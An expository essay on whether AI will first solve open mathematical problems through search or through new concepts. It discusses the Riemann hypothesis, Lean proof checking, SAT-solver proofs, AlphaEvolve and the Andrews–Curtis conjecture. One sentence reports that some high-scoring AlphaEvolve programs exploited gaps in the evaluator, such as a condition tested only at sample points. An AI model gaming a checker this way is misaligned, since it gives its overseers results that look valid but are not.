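# Search or insight: which open mathematical problems AI is likely to solve first

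## The question, the terms and the state of the Millennium problems

An open problem in mathematics is a precise question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. Mathematicians have long sorted such problems loosely into those that enough searching could settle and those that need a new idea. They expected computers to settle the search problems first, and the others much later or never.

If the division is real, the order in which AI will solve problems is predictable, and each solution is evidence of what AI can do. Solving a search problem demonstrates speed and stamina, and more computing power should bring more such solutions. If a machine solves a problem that requires insight, it has done something many forecasters expected to take longer. This is why people argue over how to interpret each new result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents (models that work through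 a task over many steps, using tools) had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the affair, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) takes his remark as a starting point. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997 largely by searching positions at enormous speed. People disagree about whether the mathematical results of 2026 were achieved in the same way.

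A week after the announcement, Bischoff's *Which million-dollar math problem could AI solve next?* described mathematicians speculating about that question. Anyone who believes that open problems divide into those that need search and those that need insight should have an answer, and should have had one before September.

### Proofs, counterexamples, search and insight

A proof is a finite chain of steps in which each step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms, and the last step is the statement to be proved. A counterexample is a case in which a general statement fails, and one is enough to refute the statement. Checking examples, however many, cannot prove a statement about all numbers. It is easy to find odd numbers greater than 5 that are sums of three primes, such as 11 = 3 + 3 + 5, but Harald Helfgott's proof that all of them are eventually ran to more than 500 pages, as Quanta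 Magazine's *Transformation* recounts.

*Exhaustive search* means checking every case in a finite list, with no judgement about which cases are promising. For example, suppose two opposite corners are cut off an eight-by-eight grid, and we want to know whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. There are only finitely many ways to lay the dominoes, so a program can try them all and report that none works. On a grid with a thousand squares to a side, the same program would not finish in any practical time.

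*Conceptual insight* means a new definition, theory or link between fields that makes a problem approachable when known methods did not. In the domino problem, the insight is to paint the squares alternately black and white. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. This short argument works for a grid of any even size, but it depends on colour, which the question never mentions and someone had to think of adding. In research, the new idea may be an entire theory that took decades to build.

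*Guided search*, which lies between the two, means trying many candidate ideas or proof steps, with a model or rule choosing which to try next and a check rejecting failures. A small example is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, which de Moura (2026) uses in *Lean*. A solver can make moves such as unfolding the definition of "odd", multiplying out or regrouping terms. Writing the number as 2k + 1 and squaring it gives 4k² + 4k + 1, which regroups as 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, and that is odd by definition. Many other legal moves lead nowhere. A good guide tries the likely ones first, and the better the guide, the harder it is to say where search stops and insight starts.

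### A single number that would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis

Some problems could be settled by finding a *finite witness*, which is a single finite object such as a counterexample. These problems seem well suited to computers, since a machine can search for the object and anyone can check it afterwards. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, although its usual statement doesn't make this obvious.

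Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend from this formula to the complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every nonreal zero (every nonreal s at which ζ(s) = 0) has real part exactly 1/2. Number theorists care about the zeros because they determine how far the count of primes can differ from a smooth estimate.

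Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that the hypothesis is true if and only if the following holds for every whole number n ≥ 1:

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, including 1 and n itself. Hₙ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the given power, and log is the natural logarithm.

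For n = 6, the divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so σ(6) = 12. On the other side of the inequality, H₆ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45. Since exp(2.45) is about 11.59 and log(2.45) is about 0.896, their product is about 10.38, and adding 2.45 gives about 12.83. This is greater than 12, so the inequality holds for n = 6. It also holds for n = 12, but more narrowly, with 28 against about 28.32. The gap is much wider for the prime number 7, whose only divisors are 1 and 7, with 8 against about 15.33.

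The equivalence rests on earlier work by Guy Robin, who compared σ(n) with e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Robin showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, σ(n) stays at or below that quantity for every n from 5041 onwards. The right-hand side of Lagarias's inequality is always a little larger than Robin's quantity, so the inequality also holds from 5041 onwards. Eric Rains checked the numbers from 1 to 5040 on a computer, so exhaustive search completed this direction of the proof. In the other direction, if the hypothesis is false, then for infinitely many n, σ(n) exceeds Robin's quantity by at least a fixed multiple of n · log log n / (log n)^β, for some β below 1/2. Lagarias's right-hand side exceeds Robin's quantity by at most 7n / log n. Among these n, the first excess is larger than the second once n is large enough, so Lagarias's inequality fails.

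So a single counterexample would have been enough to disprove the Riemann hypothesis, and it would have been easy to verify. Divisor sums are quick to compute from prime factors. For example, 5040 = 2⁴ · 3² · 5 · 7, so σ(5040) = 31 · 13 · 6 · 8 = 19,344, which is below the inequality's right-hand side of about 19,836. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, at least one counterexample would be a "colossally abundant" number. These numbers have unusually large divisor sums for their size and are built from all the small primes up to some point. Only 22 of them lie below 10¹⁸. MacArevey (2026), in *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers*, proved that the smallest counterexample would have to be superabundant, meaning that σ(n)/n is larger there than at any smaller number. A search restricted to either kind of number can skip nearly all integers.

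Trillions of successful checks would not prove the inequality, because it must hold for infinitely many n. They would also be weak evidence. Lagarias notes that any counterexample would be very large and that the inequality holds for nearly all integers even if the Riemann hypothesis is false. We should therefore expect a long run of successes at small n whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's Claude model in November 2026. No bad n exists, so a machine set to look for one would have run for ever. This makes it hard to label problems in advance, because a problem may be open to a search for a witness only if the answer goes one way, and nobody knows the answer beforehand.

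### What a proof assistant certifies

When no witness exists, somebody has to write a proof, and somebody else has to check it. A *proof assistant* is software that checks each logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians mostly use one called Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to a history on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians later built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, for it. A small core program, the kernel, checks each proof, and other people can export the proof and run it through their own checkers.

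For years, turning an ordinary argument into Lean code was slow and needed expertise, but that changed in the summer of 2026. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines, and by November the company had cut the time to 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine reports.

Lean certifies that a theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A person who forgets this can end up with a valid proof of a different statement from the one they meant. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements in the Riemann release clause by clause and finds places where the meaning depends on a single symbol. Besides the hypothesis itself,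 the release covers relatives of the zeta function. In two of the statements about these relatives, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" would make the statement false, because it would let in zeros that lie off the line.

The Lean and Mathlib communities kept the two matters apart when they vouched for the Riemann proof, a library of 17 million lines. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria. Experts in Lean and number theory must have vetted the formal statement. The code must compile. It must prove exactly the vetted statement, which two independent tools confirmed. The proof must also pass the checkers. Only the first criterion requires human judgement about meaning, which computation cannot replace.

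The last criterion matters because Lean is itself a program and can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem pass in stable versions up to 4.33.1. The Riemann library compiles in version 4.33.1, so Lean's approval alone would have left room for doubt. With the further checks it has received, the Riemann hypothesis has been checked about as thoroughly as any theorem. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof, and that its main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One of those kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

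### The seven problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered one million dollars for a solution to each. The table gives their status on 5 December 2026.

| Problem | What it asks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a closed three-dimensional space can shrink to a point, is that space a three-dimensional sphere? | Solved. Grigori Perelman posted the proof in 2002–2003; Clay awarded the prize in 2010 and Perelman declined it. |
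| Navier–Stokes | Do the equations for flowing water and air always have solutions that stay smooth? | Solved in September 2026 by OpenAI's agents. No prize yet. |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the nonreal zeros of the zeta function lie on one line? | Solved in November 2026 by Alpöge with Claude. No prize yet. |
| P versus NP | If a computer can check an answer quickly, can it also find one quickly? | Open |
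| Hodge conjecture | For certain shapes that equations define, do pieces that are themselves given by equations account for all the features called Hodge classes? | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does the value of a certain function reveal whether an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, has infinitely many solutions in fractions? | Open |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Does the theory behind elementary particles have a sound mathematical basis, with a smallest possible mass above zero? | Open |

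Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered rumours of further solutions. Later in September, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* reported that the company was near a solution to another problem, apparently the Hodge conjecture. No announcement had followed by early December.

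The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems for their depth. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes them as "not arbitrary puzzles akin to fiendish crosswords" and says they call for new structures and methods. The people who chose the problems therefore thought all seven needed new ideas. AI settled two of them within eleven weeks. Either AI can supply such ideas, or the experts misjudged what those two problems needed.

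### What Clay requires before it pays

A correct proof must meet several conditions before it can win a Millennium Prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text its board approved in 2018, the solution must answer the question in the official problem description and appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. Nobody can submit a solution directly to Clay. At least two years must pass after publication, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. Clay then decides whether the work merits detailed study. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field, and makes its decision with the help of their report.

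Clay could not pay for Navier–Stokes before September 2028 or for Riemann before November 2028, even if a journal had published each proof the day it was announced. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The rules provide for awards to people and their heirs and have no clause about software.

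A refutation can also win the prize. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, Clay accepts an answer in either direction. For the other problems, it judges a counterexample by the same procedure as a proof. But if the counterexample removes only a special case and the problem survives in a revised form, its finder may get a small award from other funds.

Computer verification does not shorten the wait. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledges that it wrote the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but it keeps them because they concern understanding as well as correctness. It expects that getting from the Riemann announcement to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

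Deciding who deserves credit for a solution may prove harder than checking that it is correct. Clay says it will look closely at whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it, and it may include the earlier authors in the award. Perelman turned down the Poincaré prize because Clay had not given it to Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to the proof. AI models learn from a large share of published mathematics, so many earlier mathematicians could have a similar claim to credit for a model's solution.

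## The case that tireless search is enough

If a model's solution draws on the published work of many mathematicians, the model's own contribution may have been mostly to try one combination of known ideas after another until something passed a check. Some commentators understood the results of 2026 this way. They thought that enough attempts can replace genius wherever a person or a computer can check an answer.

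The blogger benn argued in *Brute intelligence* (July 2026) that an AI agent need not be smarter than a mathematician if it is fast enough. Given a puzzle with a checkable answer, the agent will make dozens or hundreds of educated guesses, testing them and adjusting as it goes. benn compares this to "a million scientists working in a million labs", and old-fashioned brute force to monkeys at typewriters. benn's example is Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder who had just used ChatGPT to disprove a conjecture. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, this was the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which concerns flows through networks. Rybin sent four messages, none of which contained a mathematical hint. The first began "You should do a breakthrough", and the others told the model to keep going and not to settle for partial results. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician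 whom benn quotes, was not surprised by such results. He expects AI to find any concise counterexample that people have missed "because it's a pain to search through all this stuff".

Patience matters because mathematicians must ration their time. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, explains why people had missed the construction. Finding it took a good mathematician who was willing to spend a long time on the problem, seriously tried to refute something Erdős believed, persisted in generalising Erdős's own construction, and knew the right part of number theory. Few people met all these conditions. Bloom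 credits AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast array of techniques. *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* (Nautilus, 2026) points out that a model also has no career to damage by chasing an unlikely idea. The work on the Riemann hypothesis included 650 failed ideas.

In July, Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when functions built from polynomials have inverses. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote that brute force was highly unlikely to have located it. This may be compatible with benn's description, because Tao meant blind enumeration, while benn's agents make educated guesses, which is guided search. Neither Tao nor benn settles how much of the success comes from the guidance.

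Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already described the kind of problem that suits such a method in a Nobel lecture (Hassabis, 2024). He said it has an enormous number of possible combinations, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Some mathematical problems meet all three conditions, with a program that scores or checks answers in place of the simulator.

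### Checking every case

The four-colour theorem, the classic example of a proof by computer, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always differ. There are infinitely many maps, so no computer could check them all. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken worked out a finite set of cases that would be enough to prove the theorem, and used a computer to check them. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of fewer than 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. The computer confirmed, for each arrangement, that any map containing it needs only four colours if all smaller maps do. The smallest map needing five colours therefore cannot exist, so four colours are enough for every map.

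Thomas Hales later used a computer to prove the Kepler conjecture, which says that no stacking of equal spheres is denser than the familiar pyramid. Nautilus recounts that the referees gave up before they finished checking the proof, saying they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales and colleagues then spent about a decade rewriting every step in formal logic so that software could check it.

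By 2016 programs could divide up the cases automatically. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

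A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Proving that no colouring works for 7,825 means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ of them, a number with more than 2,300 digits and far too many to list one by one. Heule and colleagues used SAT solvers, programs that take a list of yes-or-no conditions and either find a way to satisfy them all or prove that there is none. Here the conditions were that each triple must contain both colours. The researchers first removed triples that could not affect the answer, which left 3,745 numbers to colour. They also fixed the colour of 2,520, since swapping red and blue everywhere does not affect whether a colouring works.

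Next, one program split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers. It split these again into billions of smaller cases, which a second program ruled out. This is much faster than trying colourings one at a time, because a few fixed colours force others. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 must be blue. When the forced colours clash, the program can rule out every colouring that starts that way in one step.

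The order in which the program fixed the colours greatly affected how long the search took. Heule and colleagues estimated that it would take 300,000 hours of processor time with the standard settings. After they adjusted the settings by hand, it took about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 processor cores. The search still covered every colouring, but good judgement about how to divide it had cut the processor time by almost nine tenths.

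The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can regenerate it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports rebuilding the proof and running it through a formally verified checker, which confirmed that the million cases cover every possibility and that all of them fail.

Part of the reason no valid colouring extends to 7,825 can be explained briefly. Every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and gives 625 and 7,800 the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 cannot have either colour. Heule and colleagues established the claim about those four numbers only by computation, and they ask whether a proof that people can read exists.

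### Choosing what to try

Most open problems do not come with a finite list of cases, and even a finite list can be too long to check. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten possible moves at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible paths. A computer that checked a billion paths a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to try them all. If a guide narrowed the choice to two moves at each step, there would be 2⁵⁰ paths, or about 10¹⁵, and the same computer would finish in 13 days.

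The guide must also be reliable. If only one path works and the guide keeps the right move 99% of the time, that path has about a 61% chance of surviving all 50 steps. At 90%, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to guide its search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. One illustration in the paper is the problem of joining 50 points with as many links as possible without making a triangle or a loop of four. An ordinary search would add or remove one link at a time and keep the changes that improved the score. AlphaEvolve instead starts from a short program that draws a network. The language model writes variants, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model then modifies some of the best. Very regular networks can often be drawn by short programs,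 so this search can reach networks that a link-by-link search would miss.

In the mode the researchers used most, each program is a search method that has perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far. A single slow request to the language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. For one of them, beating the published bound cost a few dollars. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) singles out an earlier success, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

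The evaluator has to be very strict, though, because some high-scoring programs exploited gaps in its checks, such as a condition tested only at sample points.

AlphaEvolve works best when better attempts receive better scores, so that the search can improve step by step. The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, from 1965, offers much less help. In its two-letter form, it concerns pairs of words written with x, y and their inverses x⁻¹ and y⁻¹, where a letter cancels if it stands next to its inverse. The pairs in question are those for which setting both words equal to the empty word forces x and y to be empty too. The conjecture is that three kinds of move can always reduce such a pair to the words x and y:

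- replace a word with its inverse
- attach the other word to its end
- put a letter in front of it and that letter's inverse behind it

For example, the words xy and y can be reduced to x and y in three moves, by inverting the second word to get y⁻¹, attaching it to the first to get xyy⁻¹ = x, and inverting the second word back. Other pairs need hundreds of moves. With 12 possible moves at each stage, there are more than 10²¹ sequences of just 20 moves. In an account by Caltech, the mathematician Ali Shehper compares the task to finding a way through "a maze the size of Earth". A good sequence may also have to make the words longer before it makes them shorter, so it is hard to measure a search's progress.

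*What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on 1,190 pairs. Visiting up to a million pairs per problem, breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences before longer ones, solved 278. Greedy search, which always continues from the shortest pair found so far, solved 533 with the same limit. A reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards which moves to make, solved 431 with a limit of 200 moves, all of which greedy search had also solved. When the researchers raised the limit from 200 to 1,200 moves during training, the program solved two pairs that greedy search had not. After the team cut redundant moves, these solutions took 195 and 381 moves. In the first, the two words grew from 17 letters in total to 29 before they shrank. Greedy search is unlikely to find such a route because it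 always tries shorter pairs first.

In newer systems, agents both propose ideas and check them. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works in rounds. Several provers receive the same problem and the same notes, and each tries to prove the statement, refute it or settle a special case without seeing the others' work. A verifier then reads all the attempts, points out gaps and updates the notes for the next round, including a record of approaches that failed. The verifier is also a language model, so it can let a false lemma into the notes, and later agents may build on it. The team ran Bolzano with a single prover, for two or four rounds, on about 3,800 open problems from research papers. They estimate that it solved about 200, though people still had to judge the results.

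### How many attempts are enough

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds of the next one succeeding. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 3,000 attempts, it is about 95%. A machine can therefore be very likely to solve the problem even if almost all its attempts fail, provided each attempt takes little enough computation that it can make thousands of them.

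Making many attempts only helps if someone can recognise a correct one. If about one in 1,000 attempts is correct, a referee who accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones will accept about ten wrong proofs along with the correct one. More attempts will not improve this ratio. If Lean checks each proof against a carefully vetted statement, almost no wrong ones should get through, which is why supporters of search consider checkable answers so important.

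In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, describes a rough way to measure how hard it is to find a missing idea. Suppose experts could complete a proof if they had a hint that takes k binary digits to write down. Without it, they could try all 2ᵏ possible hints of that length. The proof's difficulty is then roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time they need to finish once they have the hint. Finding a hint of ten digits takes about 1,000 tries, and one of 30 digits about a billion. A hint of 100 digits would take about 10³⁰, which is out of reach. So repeated attempts can make up for a missing hint only if it is short. Gowers suspects that the unit distance construction needed fairly short hints. He first thought AI had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer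 doing that by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky", though he did not claim that this had happened.

### Attempts with the same blind spots

The main objection is that attempts by one model are not independent, because they come from the same training and may all miss the same idea. Suppose that 90% of a set of open problems need an idea the model never generates, and that each attempt on the other 10% has the same 0.1% chance of success as before. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, the model will solve 63% of that 10%, or about 6% of the whole set. With 10,000 attempts at each, it will solve almost 10% of the set, and more attempts cannot raise the share above 10%.

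Real systems have this weakness to some degree. Zámečník and colleagues warn that parallel attempts may not produce independent approaches or independent errors. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels at problems where the standard ideas exist but nobody has had time to find the right combination. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new insight. Schneier observed in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026) that AI's mathematical results were generally either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. Schneier wrote this before Navier–Stokes was solved in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was completed in November.

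Later Andrews–Curtis work directly tested what more searching achieves. *The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues, 2026) returned to the same 1,190 pairs with a better kind of move. It treats each word as a ring, cuts both rings open and inserts one word into the other at a place where letters cancel, so a single move replaces many. With these moves, greedy search solved problems that had previously taken a million visits after visiting only 614 pairs. It solved 604 of the 1,190 within 10,000 visits. But raising the limit to one million visits solved only 36 more, and raising it again to ten million solved none of the remaining 550, which are still unsolved.

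Nobody knows whether those 550 pairs have solutions. The full conjecture also covers larger sets of words, with as many words as letters, and some solvable sets are known to need a number of moves that grows faster than exponentially with the length of the words. Nobody has shown this for the 550 pairs, but if they are similar, their solutions may be far beyond the reach of any search. The pairs may also have no solutions. Fagan and McCammond (2026), in *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples*, call a version of the conjecture that allows additional moves "wide open, likely to be false", and if that version is false, so is the original. A failed search looks the same whether a solution is out of reach or doesn't exist, so showing that a pair has no solution would take a different kind of argument.

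Supporters of search can reply that researchers could use a better model or a more varied set of starting points. Suppose either change reduced the share of blocked problems from 90% to 60%. Then 1,000 attempts at each problem would solve about 25% of the set, a much bigger gain than from making ten times as many attempts with the old model.

There is some evidence that variety helps. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse with only the strongest models than when it also used weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models suggested different approaches. They also asked it to find the smallest possible Nikodym set. This is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. On its own, AlphaEvolve found only sets much larger than the best known. When the researchers told it what size was possible,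 but not how to achieve it, it immediately did far better and eventually matched the best known size up to a small error. The model could already produce the necessary ideas, but the search had not been reaching them.

In that experiment, however, people supplied the hint. Researchers also chose the new moves in the Andrews–Curtis work, where greedy search with a budget of a million visits solved 640 pairs, compared with 533 using the old moves. When Shehper and colleagues built combined moves from sequences that their learning program had found, the improvement was modest. Rybin's result is better evidence that a model can widen its own search, because his four messages contained no mathematics.

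## The case that the hardest problems need new concepts

A model that widens its own search, as Rybin's did, still works with mathematics that people have already written down. Many mathematicians think the greatest problems remain unsolved because nobody has yet defined the concepts needed to state a solution. In their view, no amount of trying existing steps will produce those definitions.

In March 2026, in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Terence Tao whether a computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to contain new ideas. Tao said nobody knew. He said mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are "pretty sure" it needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas. But he allowed for exceptions. The four-colour theorem was proved by brute force and still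 has no elegant proof. The Riemann hypothesis might be false, in which case a large computation could find a zero off the critical line. An AI might also get lucky with some famous problem and find a "backdoor" that everyone else had missed.

One of the possibilities in Tao's answer, connecting two existing areas, is much closer to what AI already did well. But Tao had not seen AI make progress on the stubborn part of a problem. He said that in a typical paper in a top journal, existing methods deal with about 80% of the problem and the author must invent a technique for the rest. AI could work through the standard methods, often with fewer mistakes than a person. When an attempt failed, though, it started again from the beginning instead of reaching a partial result and building on it.

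Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave Epoch AI, a research group, a fuller version of the argument. He separates problems that lack ideas from problems that are "attention-bottlenecked", which a few good mathematicians would solve if they spent enough time on them. Litt presumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would involve "objects and theories that don't yet exist". He listed what would persuade him that AI could do such work: an interesting new definition, a conjecture about a new phenomenon, the beginnings of a theory, or a technique with no precursor in the literature. He had seen none of these, and he predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem by itself within ten years.

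That forecast failed quickly, because OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026. Litt had already changed his mind on a related question. In 2025 he had bet at three to one that AI would not be producing papers as good as the year's best by 2030, but Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying in February that he now expected to lose. In *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt 2026), published on 1 September, he still thought that models struggled to build theories and find the right questions.

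Others said much the same in August, after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten research problems using about $2,000 of computation. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* collected two reactions. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre, said that machines generally solve well-defined problems whose proofs resemble known ones, and that inventing concepts and theoretical frameworks "is quite another matter". Javier Aramayona, who directs a mathematics institute in Madrid, expected people to keep deciding which questions are worth asking. Noam Brown of OpenAI also said that his company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", in a remark that The Algorithmic Bridge reprints.

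### Problem solvers and theory builders

The argument draws on an old division in mathematics between theory builders and problem solvers. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from around 2000, Gowers distinguishes mathematicians who think the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better from those who think the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both views, but few agree with them equally. Michael Atiyah, a theory builder, said he had never started with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics". Paul Erdős, a problem solver, left behind an enormous number of problems and much less theory.

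Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, gave the theory builders their best-known image. In a memoir that nLab quotes in English, he compares a problem to a nut that one can either attack with a hammer or leave in water for weeks and months until "hand pressure is enough" to open it. He also describes a rising sea that slowly surrounds hard ground. On this view, a mathematician should build general theory around a problem until the solution becomes almost obvious. If a problem can be solved only this way, making more direct attempts, or making them faster, won't help.

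Gowers warns that the labels "problem solver" and "theory builder" oversimplify, and problem solvers have deep ideas too. One of Erdős's most famous proofs needed a way to colour the links of a network red or blue so that no large group of points was linked entirely in one colour. Erdős chose each colour at random instead of designing a colouring, and showed that the expected number of bad groups was below one, so some colouring had none. That idea opened up a branch of combinatorics. It is a conceptual insight, though it came from a single problem and needed no elaborate theory. Theory builders also often have a particular problem in mind. John D. Cook's blog post *Problem solvers and theory builders* includes a passage from *Mathematics without Apologies* which says that even Grothendieck's theories addressed "specific problems with ancient roots".

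### The Weil conjectures

One of those problems, the Weil conjectures, is perhaps the best example of theory coming first. André Weil stated the conjectures in 1949. They concern the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems. An example is y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts. Eight of the 25 possible pairs (x, y) are solutions, including (0, 1). Geometers add one "point at infinity", which makes nine.

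The remainders modulo 5 sit inside larger finite number systems with 25, 125, 625 and more elements. There the same equation has 27, 108 and 675 solutions, again counting the point at infinity. The sequence looks irregular, but a short formula gives every term. In the system with 5ʳ elements, the number of solutions is

1 − αʳ − βʳ + 5ʳ

where α and β are the two complex numbers that satisfy z² + 3z + 5 = 0. For r = 1, α + β = −3, so the formula gives 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

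Both α and β have size exactly √5. This is the curve's version of the Riemann hypothesis. If we combine the counts into a zeta function, the condition puts all its zeros on the line with real part 1/2. The condition also limits how much the number of solutions can differ from 5ʳ + 1. In the 1940s, Weil had proved the corresponding statement for all curves. He now conjectured that similar formulas, with similar restrictions on the sizes, hold for smooth shapes of every dimension.

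Weil also saw a pattern in the number of terms of each size. The formula above has one term of size 1, two of size (√5)ʳ and one of size 5ʳ. Over the complex numbers, an equation of this type describes the surface of a doughnut. That surface is in one piece, has two independent loops (one through the hole, one around it) and encloses one cavity, so the counts are again 1, 2 and 1.

Such numbers come from *homology*, an algebraic way of counting holes. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts how it arose. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, because it has a hole. Mathematicians took until the end of the 19th century to find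 an algebraic definition of a hole that let them prove the corrected formula.

Holes might help count solutions because of a theorem in topology by Solomon Lefschetz. It counts the points a map leaves in place by alternately adding and subtracting contributions from holes of each dimension. Finite number systems have a natural map that raises every coordinate to the fifth power. Modulo 5, this map changes nothing; for example, 2⁵ is 32, which leaves remainder 2. In the larger systems, it moves every number except the original five. The solutions modulo 5 are therefore exactly the solutions that the map leaves in place. If Lefschetz's theorem applied, a formula like the one above would follow immediately.

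But it did not apply, because ordinary homology depends on continuous paths and surfaces, while the points of a shape over a finite number system are separate, with nothing between them to form a loop. Geometers needed a new theory of *cohomology*, a close relative of homology, that would count the holes in such a shape correctly and still obey Lefschetz's theorem. Jean-Pierre Serre pointed out that this theory could not use ordinary fractions as coefficients, since for some curves no such theory could give the right answer.

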